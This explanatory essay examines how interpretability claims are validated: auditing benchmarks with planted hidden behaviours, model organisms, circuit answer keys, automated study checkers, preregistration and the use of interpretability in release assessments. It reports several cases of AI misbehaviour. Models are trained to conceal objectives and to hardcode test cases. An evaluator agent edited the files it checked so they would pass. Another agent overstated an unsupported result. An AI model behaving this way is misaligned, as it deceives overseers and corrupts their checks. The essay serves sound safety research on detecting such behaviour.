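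*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) tested nine widely used explanation methods on images, tables and time series with known answers, and found significant limitations. Work on circuits still has no standard set of such tests. In November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, described shared benchmarks as an open problem. It also left open whether explanations of a network's mechanism have an objective ground truth.

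### Hunting for a hidden behaviour

Safety researchers are more interested in whether a method can uncover something that a model conceals. In 2025, Samuel Marks, whose team had produced the biography classifier, tested this with a different group of colleagues. They gave a language model a hidden objective, to please the automated scorer used in its training, and trained it not to reveal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

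This is a much harder test than a blinded rating study, because the teams had to name an objective that the organisers already knew, whereas a rater can call a latent interpretable without any risk of being wrong. But only four teams took part, all studying the same model, and the Wilson interval for three successes out of four is 30 to 95 percent. The teams could also use techniques besides SAEs, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. The organisers couldn't simply repeat the exercise with the same teams and different tools, because people who know the answer can't look for it again.

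Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as necessary. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each of them 16 times with each tool and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct.

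| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Generated user messages, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to replies, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Amplified "honesty" direction in the activations | 22.3% |

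The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that do use them raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

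Individual cases show where the process broke down. One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. With three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE produced a directly relevant latent about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

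In the second case, the tool had found good evidence but the reader failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents become more capable. The gap is hard to detect without a planted answer, because a researcher who didn't know about the cheating would probably have correctly labelled the latent "programming problems" and stopped investigating.

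Scoring against a known answer also requires judgment. A person or a model has to decide whether "the model flatters people" is close enough to "the model defers to users even when they are wrong". The original Llama model may also have had quirks, and an agent that discovered one would get no credit for a true finding.

### One behaviour, many ways to plant it

In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent for the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this difference directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. "Model organism" is the field's name for a model with a planted behaviour, after the mice and fruit flies of biology.

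The researchers planted three harmless behaviours in small language models: belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training so that every version of a model showed its behaviour about equally often. Without this adjustment, a method might do well simply because the behaviour was stronger.

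One of their tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The team gave it activations from text unrelated to the planted behaviour. A language model that did not know the behaviour then tried to identify it. The results varied widely between training methods, and the method that made one behaviour easiest to find often did not do so for another. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation was probably not just noise.

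Two results suggest that the usual planted behaviours are too easy to find. Most researchers plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Szablewski and colleagues also tried working it into the model's original training data, to imitate how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident. The oracle's success rate on these versions averaged 10.8 percent.

They also trained fresh "student" models on the answers of models that already had the behaviour. The oracle identified the behaviour in 16.3 percent of attempts on students, compared with 41.1 percent on the models trained directly. Students learn only from another model's ordinary answers and never see the narrow training examples. Those examples may be written in an unnatural style that leaves traces in the activations, which the oracle picks up. If so, some of the oracle's apparent success came from detecting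 how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

Mixing unrelated text into the training examples, a popular remedy, didn't reliably make the behaviour harder to find. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracle's success rate twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. The tools also generally did best when they could compare the model with the version from before the behaviour was added, but auditors of a real system may have no such version.

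The models in this study had only about a billion parameters, and a love of Italian food is very different from deception, so the percentages may not apply to the systems people worry about. But the direction of the result is a problem for any benchmark with a single recipe, because passing it shows only that a method can find one behaviour planted in one way. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on many recipes, including students, and reporting how strongly each model shows its behaviour.

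Even with more recipes, researchers could plant only mechanisms that they know how to describe. Each behaviour in *AuditBench* can be stated in a sentence, because somebody had to describe it before training a model to show it. Success on these benchmarks is therefore little evidence of whether a method would find a mechanism that a network developed unprompted and that nobody knows how to describe.

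## Published explanations used as the answer key

When a network learns a mechanism on its own, researchers often use a published explanation of it as the known answer. A new tool seems to work if it reaches the same conclusion as a respected paper. But that conclusion usually depends on how one team interpreted its evidence, so the test makes that team's interpretation the standard for other researchers' interpretations.

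### Grading an agent against six analyses

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to explain the components of circuits, and graded it against published explanations. Most of the components were attention heads, the units in an attention layer that each copy information from some tokens to others. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and started with 20 example prompts and a list of components that earlier researchers had identified. It could check which tokens a head attends to, which output words its activations favour, and how the output changes when activations from another prompt replace its own. It proposed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them until it settled on a description. A separate step then grouped the components by function.

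The answer key came from published analyses of six circuits. The best known handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues described this circuit in 2022 and sorted its attention heads into groups such as "name movers", which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. For each component the agent described, a judge model, GPT-5, picked the published group description that best matched the agent's. The agent got credit if the published analysis had put the component in that group.

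The agent scored fairly well, but some of its score was easy to get. The judge chose among two to seven descriptions, so a random choice would be right 14 to 50 percent of the time. One circuit continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and its two published groups are four blocks of neurons and eight attention heads. Sorting the components by type would reproduce that grouping perfectly without an experiment.

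### Doubtful labels in the key

Haklay and colleagues examined cases where the agent disagreed with the papers and found that the error was sometimes in the papers. One analysis had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of 150 examples of ordinary text.

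The label "previous-token head" still has some basis. The head picks the previous token much more often than it would by chance, and the label originally described its role in one task rather than in all text. But the name suggests a rule, and the head follows that rule less than half the time. An agent could reasonably give it a different name, and would lose marks for doing so.

The evidence is stronger for a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The original researchers had labeled 40 of its heads "value fetchers", which should attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. They reported that only 12 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and one did so in 2 percent. Another head's output pointed to a wrong object 66 percent of the time. Four of the eight researchers on the new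 study had co-written the original analysis, so they were finding fault with their own labels.

### Right answers by different routes

Haklay and colleagues also tried a much simpler system. The same language model received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote a description in one pass, and it could not run any tests. This system scored about as well as the agent.

The scoring could hardly have shown the value of the agent's experiments, though they may also have been wasted effort. For example, the agent tested one name mover head on sentences about companies instead of people and concluded that it works only for human names. The published description includes no such limit. The judge only had to find the closest match, so the agent would have received the same credit whether this extra claim was true or false. The score also can't distinguish a lucky first guess from a conclusion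 that survived several attempts to refute it.

### Remembering the papers

A language model may also have memorized the published answers. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude, without web access or experimental results, to list everything it could about the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. The printed part of its answer identifies 16 of the 18 heads by layer and number and puts them in their published groups, but adds two wrong heads to one group. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

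This wasn't obvious from the agent's ordinary work. Claude didn't mention recognising the task, usually described the heads in its own words, and still made mistakes. When asked about the box-tracking circuit, it said it did not know of one, but then guessed a sequence of steps much like the published one. Researchers have analysed few circuits in detail, and many of them involve similar operations, so a guess informed by the literature can come close to the published explanation.

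To find out how much the agent depended on its experiments, the team mixed noise into the results:

reported result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent saw the real results when α was 0 and only shuffled ones when α was 1. Its accuracy barely fell until α passed 0.7, then dropped sharply, so memory alone can't account for the score.

The flat stretch before it is harder to interpret. If a head gives 0.87 of its attention to the correct name and α is 0.7, the correct name still gets at least 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.26, while the shuffled copy adds 0.7 × 0.87 = 0.61 to a random token. In a single prompt, the random token looks more important. Over ten prompts, however, the correct name gets at least 0.26 every time while the random token keeps changing, so a careful reader could still find the pattern without reading the paper. When α is 0.9, the correct name's share drops to 0.09.

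The sharp drop doesn't rule out some help from memory either. The agent's instructions were to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might have followed misleading results even when it remembered better ones. A cleaner test would use circuits that were unpublished when the model was trained.

### Swapping heads instead of matching papers

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what it writes to the current position (OV). The team swapped each set separately on 40 examples per task and calculated

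distance = ½ × (√JSD(KQ swap) + √JSD(OV swap))

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. It is 0 if they stay the same.

They then scored each way of grouping the heads. For one head, the standard silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. A head at an average distance of 0.20 from its own group and 0.25 from the next scores 0.2. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the averages over all the heads in each circuit:

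| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

This is good evidence in the experts' favour. They had not used the swap test to form their groups, yet in all five circuits their groups scored well above random ones and at least slightly above the agent's average. The agent's best run beat them on three tasks, but picking the best of 15 runs gives it an advantage. The experts' lead is small on some tasks, and a score of 0.02 for the colours task means its groups are barely separate.

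However, like the faithfulness score for circuits, the swap test can't detect a wrong name. The box-tracking circuit may have good groups with a poor name, since its published groups score 0.17 even though most of its "value fetchers" don't reliably attend to the right value. The distance could also mislead. Two heads with little effect on the output would look alike whatever they do, and heads that do the same job in layers far apart might look different because they receive different inputs. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

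### Two accounts of one network, and a third

An answer key can be wrong even when the network is tiny and its task is fully understood. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine two shuffles of five items. Given two of the 120 possible shuffles, the network must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as the two together.

They concluded that the network replaces each shuffle with a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with every possible answer c:

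score(c) = trace( M(a) × M(b) × M(c)⁻¹ )

The trace, which is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, is largest when c is correct, because the matrices then cancel out. Two families of matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the matrix product for the main family, the network did worse than guessing. They reported that all their networks used this method, including ones trained on other groups of operations.

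Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and came to a different conclusion. In their account, the neurons check simple facts about where items go. For example, one neuron checks whether the two shuffles together move the first item to fifth place. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it puts that item. The second contributes the opposite of one of these numbers, depending on which place it moves to fifth. The sum is zero exactly when the item ends up fifth, as it does if the first shuffle puts it in second place (2) and the second moves whatever is in second place to fifth (−2). Enough of these checks identify the answer without any matrix multiplication. The shuffles that share such a fact form a coset, which gives the account its name.

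Stander and colleagues reviewed the earlier evidence and argued that most of it fits cosets equally well. For example, counting the cosets that two shuffles share gives numbers that correlate with the trace. They found no sign of the matrices or their multiplication, except in the simplest case, which only tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. In their causal tests, reversing the signs of both shuffles' contributions left accuracy at 100 percent, as their account predicted, while reversing only one reduced it to zero.

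Both papers passed peer review. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. The neurons' weights are built from a small, fixed set of vectors that the matrices rearrange among themselves, and this structure produces both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the multiplication step as a black box, and the coset account left many possible weights open, including some that wouldn't work.

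Wu and colleagues had a stricter test than either earlier team. They wrote a program that builds an idealised network from an explanation and checks, for each pair of shuffles, whether

lead of the correct answer in the idealised network > largest possible difference between the two networks' outputs

A good explanation should guarantee that the real network is highly accurate without the need to try every input. The paper's explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. The coset account guaranteed only 0 percent accuracy for all 100.

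That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgment, and that they may have been too pessimistic about the parts the coset account leaves open. Their own account also failed on about half of the networks. In many of these, they found that the weights did differ from the account, so the failed guarantees exposed gaps in their understanding that they might otherwise have missed.

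Their check of the causal tests is more worrying. They repeated the tests by Stander and colleagues on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results again favored that account. The tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them did little to confirm it, because a network that worked differently would also have passed.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this dispute to argue for continuous public review of such claims. It attributes the conflict to inconsistent methods, but the two teams trained the same kind of network on the same task. They differed mainly in which pattern they recognised in the neurons and took to be the mechanism.

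An agent that reported cosets in mid-2023 would have failed a test based on the only account published at the time. Once the coset paper appeared, its grade would have depended on which paper the organisers chose. Later researchers also build on published accounts. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) starts from the matrix account, including the multiplication step that Wu and colleagues consider unexplained, and extends it. The extension may still be right, but agreement between the two papers wouldn't be independent evidence for that step.

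### Checking the work instead of the answer

Evaluators can avoid relying on a published answer by checking whether a study's own code and data support its claims. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent for this purpose. MechEvalAgent reads a study's plan and report, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether the findings hold in a new setting. It then grades the study pass or fail on each of up to 23 checklist items.

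The team used it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half on questions with published answers and half on open ones, and the other ten were code collections from human researchers' papers. Human experts found 87 failures, of which MechEvalAgent caught 67. It also reported 51 that they had missed. (The paper's breakdown by category implies 68.)

In one case, an AI agent studied the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. It wrote that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, meaning it favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent remembered the published conclusion. An evaluator that read only the report might have believed it. In another case, a report gave a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it used only the first 20 examples. The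 human expert noticed nothing wrong, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full data.

More than 90 percent of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, but this overstates the problem because an output needed to fail only one of 11 items, and it failed an item if any of three runs marked it as failed. The items include repeated code, which doesn't change a result. Errors while running the code were the most common problem, occurring in 73 percent of outputs, and AI agents often fixed these in their next step. The reproduced numbers differed from the original ones by more than the permitted 5 percent in 11 of the 30 outputs, but the conclusion changed in only one.

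Human judgment was again the standard for testing the evaluator. Three of the paper's authors served as experts, but only one judged each output, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed. MechEvalAgent matched their verdicts on more than 80 percent of items. The experts also rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, which is some evidence that the extra failures were real. But they knew the assessments came from MechEvalAgent, and a detailed explanation of a fault can persuade someone who would not have found it alone. The experts also caught problems that MechEvalAgent missed, such as a figure from one task that an agent had presented as an average over several.

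MechEvalAgent, which runs the code, agreed with the experts on 81 percent of reproducibility items, compared with 57 percent for a version that could read the code but not run it and 26 percent for one that saw only the report. MechEvalAgent also needed supervision, because in early tests it sometimes changed the files it was checking so that they would pass.

Rerunning a study's code and getting the same numbers can still leave it unclear whether the study's explanation is correct. Most of the measurements behind the matrix and coset accounts were probably sound, and Stander and colleagues saw the matrix pattern themselves but explained it differently. A checker that reran both studies might well have passed both.

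## Fixing predictions before seeing the data

Rerunning a study's code shows whether the reported analysis gives the reported numbers, but not how many other analyses the researchers tried first or which one they would have reported if the data had come out differently. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by writing down, before they see the data, what they expect to find and what result would count against their prediction.

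### How the choices multiply

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a language model relies on a certain group of attention heads to handle dates. The researcher could reasonably use any of three datasets, two measures of performance, 12 layers, three ways of disabling a head, and four thresholds for deciding which heads belong to the group. That makes

3 × 2 × 12 × 3 × 4 = 864

possible analyses, and a reviewer would probably accept any of them. Defensible choices like these are researcher degrees of freedom. If the heads had nothing to do with dates and each analysis had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 43 of the 864 would still find an effect.

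A researcher needn't try many analyses to get a false alarm. If each has a 5 percent chance of producing one, the chance of at least one false alarm in k independent analyses is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 64 percent when k is 20. Analyses of the same model overlap, so the chance grows more slowly. But Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a simulation in which varying five common choices in psychology raised the false-positive rate from 5 percent to over 60. Researchers can get false alarms this way without being dishonest. Someone who notices a promising pattern in layer 7, and then picks the dataset that shows it most clearly, may sincerely think it was the natural dataset to use.

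Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba, a family of language models that carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every token. Their design combined 4 models, 6 interventions, 7 sets of components, 6 sets of layers, 4 tasks and 3 random seeds, or 12,096 combinations, of which they ran half. For one model and one dataset, interfering with one group of heads did 6.36 times as much damage as interfering with another when the threshold for joining a group was 0.3, but 1.02 times as much when it was 1.0. A team that chose the threshold after seeing these results could have reported either a large difference or almost none.

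Jiang and Zhang fixed the threshold at 0.5 in advance, which gave a ratio of 4.77, and they also published the other values. Fixing it in advance shows that they didn't choose it for its result, but it doesn't show that 0.5 is the right threshold. They attribute the ratio mainly to the second group having more heads.

### From a hunch to a verdict

Pre-registration means recording predictions, analysis and pass marks before seeing the data they concern. For the latent that seems to respond to the letters "coff", it could work like this:

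1. The researcher explores freely, reading examples and trying out sentences, and comes to suspect that the latent responds to "coff" whatever the word means.
2. The researcher records a prediction with a pass mark. The latent will be active on at least 90 percent of new sentences that contain "coffee", "coffin" or "coffer", and on at most 10 percent of sentences about espresso that contain none of them. The record also fixes the model, the layer and the activation that counts as active.
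3. Someone who has not seen the latent's activations writes 50 sentences of each kind.
4. A program runs the sentences once and applies the pass marks. A result of 89 percent is a failure.
5. The researcher reports the verdict and every departure from the plan, such as three sentences dropped because of typing errors.

The rival label, "references to coffee", makes the opposite prediction about coffins and espresso, so the two labels can't both pass.

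This example is easy because a program can check for letters. If the label were "flattery", someone would have to decide which sentences are flattering, and the researcher would need to fix that judgment in advance too. Raters who can't see the activations could sort the sentences before the run, and the researcher could record how many raters must agree and what happens to a disputed sentence. If a language model does the judging, the researcher should record its exact version and prompt, as Vaccaro (2026) recommends in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. For a search for a planted behaviour, the researcher could also list some near misses, such as "defers to users" for "flatters people", and mark in advance whether each counts as a match.

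A numerical rule can also replace a rater. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied language models that write the wrong sign, plus or minus, in otherwise correct mathematics. They call a layer a "stamp" if it pushes for the same sign whatever the model is writing, and an "amplifier" if it strengthens the sign the model has already chosen. To classify a layer, they measured how much it contributed to the plus in cases where the model wrote one. The layer is a stamp if the whole confidence interval for that contribution is below zero, and an amplifier if the whole interval is above zero. Otherwise, they don't classify it.

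Under the rule, one layer of the Gemma model counted as a stamp on determinants the model got wrong (−0.98) and as an amplifier on those it got right (+2.30), so neither name fits the layer in general. Someone who looked only at a chart of the errors would probably have called it a stamp.

### Four scorecards

Two more papers from 2026 report the results of registered predictions. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models that learned a grammatical rule and then lost it in the same training run. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) studied merged models, which combine the weight changes from separately trained skills. Zhu asked whether a measure of interference between the skills explains why some of these models fail.

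| Study | What the researchers registered | Outcome | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Sreedhar | 42 predictions and 7 falsifiers | 22 passed, 12 failed, 8 unscoreable; 2 falsifiers triggered | The researchers' own GitHub repository |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 29 checks | 23 passed, 6 missed | Criteria frozen in Git |
| Zhu | 14 predictions in the original study | 7 held, 4 failed, 3 split | A versioned log, released with the code |
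| Jiang and Zhang | The grid and its main predictions, including 3 about measurement | Of those 3, 1 held, 1 failed and 1 held only in some models | A trail of amendments from version 0 to version 6 |

Li and Sreedhar use "falsifier" to mean a result that would count against a whole part of their theory. The grammatical rule in their main experiment is that "she" should follow "Sue cried because". One model got 94 percent of the test items right by step 925 of its training and almost none by step 3,500. The researchers committed in advance to counting the outcome as a failure if adding examples of the rule to the training text did not bring the rule back. The rule did not come back, even when the examples were three times as frequent as in another collection of text on which models keep the rule.

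That failure became half of the paper's main finding, that changing the examples can destroy the rule but adding them can't restore it. Because of the record, readers can tell that the second half was a surprise and that any explanation of it is a new hypothesis that still needs testing.

Li and Sreedhar could not score eight of the predictions because the experiments did not meet conditions they had set for a result to count. In one experiment, their edit to the training text damaged unrelated abilities in two of three runs, so they discarded a result that would otherwise have been a correct prediction. Writing the condition before seeing the data matters because a team could also use one to discard an unwelcome result.

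Zhu also recorded a confidence level for each prediction. Nine of the 14 had both a numerical confidence and a clear outcome. Their average confidence was 59 percent, and five of the nine (56 percent) held. These predictions could easily have failed, and Zhu seems to have judged the risk well. But the seven predictions that held overall include one, made with "high" confidence, that all the numerical checks would pass. It counts as much in the total as a prediction that Zhu gave an even chance.

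The totals also depend on how a researcher divides up the predictions. Zhu registered the direction and the size of one effect separately, which produced one success and one failure. Elsewhere, a prediction that was right in kind but wrong in size counted as a single "split". A stricter scorer could count all three splits as failures, so that only half of the 14 predictions held.

One of Zhu's four failed predictions may have been correct. Zhu predicted that one pair of merged skills would create 1.3 to 2.0 times as much new interference within the layers as another pair, but the measured ratio was only 1.02 to 1.15. An audit, with its own rules fixed in advance, then found that most of the measured interference was rounding error. More precise arithmetic gave a ratio of 1.81 to 1.90, inside the predicted range. Zhu left the verdict as "failed" and reported the new ratio separately. The new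 ratio is probably more accurate, but it comes from a correction made after the prediction had failed.

Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases to choose their layers and pass marks, and kept another 2,253 for the tests. When they removed a single direction from the activations of a Llama model, 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in calculus problems changed. The same intervention changed almost none in Phi-4, although both models settle on the sign in their late layers. Registration doesn't reduce the uncertainty from a small sample, and the Wilson interval for 13 out of 14 is about 69 to 99 percent, but the difference between the models is much too large for that uncertainty to matter.

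Jiang and Zhang registered their grid but not the analyses behind their title, which they added during revision, as they state in an appendix. The title refers to their finding that disabling either of two groups of heads can do similar damage, even though the groups have only 13 of 254 members in common, so neither is "the" circuit. The finding may well be right, and one of their failed predictions offers some support for it. They had expected at least three of four existing measures to overlap substantially with theirs (above 0.4) on which units matter, but the overlap was 0.07 to 0.15. Still, the introduction describes the evidence as a pre-registered grid, so a reader could easily assume that the title claim had passed a registered test.

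### Who keeps the record

Git, which programmers use to track changes to files, records a date for every change, but the person making the change can set that date and rewrite the history before anyone else sees it. Nothing suggests that any of these researchers did so, but readers have to trust them. Filing the plan with an outside registry such as OSF Registries takes little effort and provides stronger evidence, because the registry sets the date and keeps a copy that the researchers can't secretly change.

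In the Registered Reports model, which Maziarz describes, a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the experiment takes place. The researchers then have less reason to hide a failed prediction, since the journal won't reject the paper for it. Registering a plan does not by itself remove the temptation to hide failures. Maziarz cites a review that found about half of pre-registered psychology experiments did not report all their registered hypotheses.

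### Predict, intervene, validate

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) proposes a standard procedure for interpretability. The researcher first derives a prediction from the claimed mechanism, registers it, and tests it blind on networks that weren't used in the discovery. Next, the researcher alters the mechanism at several strengths, with controls, and measures the effects. Finally, the researcher tests whether the claim still holds in a new setting, without readjusting the method.

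Bugaud fixed predictions in advance for small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The predictions concerned dimensions of the networks' internal state that do not vary with the input. On 300 newly trained networks, 97.8 percent of the positive predictions were correct, and they covered 92.0 percent of the true cases. All 393 controlled interventions broke the mechanism as expected. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their registered thresholds, which may be the most reassuring result because it shows that the thresholds were strict enough to reject most ideas.

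The procedure is meant for claims about a population of networks. A team can train 300 small networks, but someone who studies a commercial chatbot has only one. They could hold back some prompts for testing or wait for the next version of the model, though new prompts for the same network are a weaker test than a new network.

### When the pilot has already given the answer

Vaccaro, who writes about behavioural experiments on AI agents, argues that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can search through many versions of an experiment and readers will see only the last one. Vaccaro is replying to economists who doubt the benefit of registration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment", since anyone who distrusts the result can run it again.

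Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates shift towards a number they have just been given, running 2,430 versions of the test that varied the model, the system prompt, the questions and a few other choices. Depending on these choices, the results ranged from a strong effect in the expected direction to a strong effect in the opposite one. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as evidence that the effect is robust. Publishing the code for those three would let others reproduce the result, but it wouldn't reveal the versions the researcher left out.

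Experiments on a model's internals can also take little computing time. Jiang and Zhang logged about 170 hours for all their intervention sweeps, or less than two minutes per combination, and ran nearly all of them on a single consumer graphics card.

Pilot experiments that are quick to run can make a registration meaningless. A fixed network gives the same activations every time it reads the same text, so a researcher who has privately run the experiment can "predict" its result perfectly. Even new text may not help much. If an intervention changed the answer on 180 of 200 pilot prompts, a registered prediction that it will change the answer on more than half of 200 similar prompts is almost certain to pass. A test is more informative if the claim could plausibly fail it, for example because the test uses text from a different source or a different model.

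Zhu froze seven of the 14 predictions after running two of the 1,296 planned cases as a pilot. Zhu disclosed this small preview, but even two cases could hint at the direction of an effect. In Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether the results influenced their hypotheses. This relies on their honesty, though making a false statement on the record is riskier than saying nothing. Li and Sreedhar went further by training a separate set of models and leaving them unexamined for a later replication, with predictions already registered.

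### Room for exploration

Registration could also burden exploratory work, which makes up much of interpretability. Bricken and colleagues noticed only while reading examples that one latent responded to base64 that encodes readable text, so nobody could have registered that prediction. Detailed plans take time to write, and researchers may have to report an analysis they have since decided is poor.

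The usual reply is that registration applies only to claims researchers present as tests. They can still explore freely and report what they find if they label it as exploratory. Li and Sreedhar label their analyses of individual attention heads this way, and these analyses are not on the scorecard. In the base64 case, the guess about readable text depended on some luck and perceptiveness, but writing down the expected result before decoding the examples would have taken only a minute.

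Plans can also include choices that depend on early results. Vaccaro suggests writing these choices as rules, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy is above 90 percent.

### Do hidden tests matter?

Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, questions a central argument for registration. Suppose that a researcher compares two groups and gets a p-value of 0.061, then removes an outlier, gets 0.032, and reports only the second test. On the view of the philosopher Deborah Mayo, the researcher had two chances of a false alarm, so the true error rate is up to

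1 − 0.95² = 0.098

instead of 0.05. Rubin answers that 0.098 is the error rate for a different claim, namely that at least one of the two null hypotheses is false. The researcher made a claim only about the second, and that test still has an error rate of 5 percent. Similarly, if officials test 20 athletes for drugs and announce only the one positive result, the other 19 tests don't make that one any less accurate.

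Rubin's argument is sound within its scope, but it deliberately leaves aside the probability that a reported finding is false, which is often what readers care about. Rubin also accepts that hidden results can bias a broader conclusion if they are relevant to it and count as evidence of no effect. Suppose a team disables 20 layers one at a time and reports only that layer 13 affects whether a model refuses a request. The team may state the error rate for layer 13 correctly, but if it concludes that the model handles refusals in its middle layers, the missing results for layers 12 and 14 matter a great deal. Readers are also more likely to believe the result if they think the team had a reason to expect layer 13.

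Rubin would rather rely on critics to ask why the team tested only layer 13. Critics should ask this, and they may think of experiments the team never considered. But the team already knows what it tried, so it can write this down much more easily than a critic can guess it.

In an earlier paper, *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, Rubin (2025) objects to registered plans that allow deviations. In Mayo's account, a claim has passed a severe test if it probably would have failed had it been false. Supporters of registration argue that it lets outsiders judge how severe a test was. Rubin points out that if researchers may change the plan whenever the data seem to call for it, nobody can say how often the procedure would pass a false claim. This is a good reason to treat a result as exploratory if it depends on a change made after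 seeing the data. The objection is less of a problem for an amendment that concerns new data. For example, after their attempts to restore the lost rule had failed, Li and Sreedhar registered a new prediction about the timing of the added examples before training any of the models that would test it.

Maziarz argues that even an ideal registration, one that leaves no choices open, wouldn't fix a field whose results fail to replicate. Journals reward novelty and results often depend on small details of design, so each team has a reason to register a design that is likely to contradict earlier work. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". The field can then accumulate conflicting results even if every team follows its plan honestly. Even if every team used the same design and there was no effect to find, one team in 20 would be expected to report one.

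As a remedy, Maziarz and Vaccaro both discuss analysing many reasonable versions of an experiment instead of defending one. Vaccaro suggests registering the whole set and a rule for combining the results. Jiang and Zhang's grid comes close to this. The approach is practical in interpretability because extra versions are so easy to run.

Registering predictions in advance would help with results that depend on the choice of threshold or dataset, but it would not help researchers choose between two explanations that fit the same results. For example, one team explained a kind of network in terms of matrices, and another explained the same kind in terms of cosets. Each team could have registered its main tests and passed them. It would have been more useful for both teams to register an experiment on which the two explanations disagreed, and to commit beforehand to what each result would mean.

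## What a claim should show before safety decisions rest on it

At least one leading AI company already cites readings of its models' internals when it assesses whether a model is safe to release. Because a wrong reading can contribute to the release of an unsafe model, readings used this way need more support than those used only in research papers.

### Interpretability in a release assessment

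Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a detailed example. The two are the same model with different safeguards. A capable model might hide its intentions during safety tests, so the company compared what the model wrote with what its activations seemed to represent.

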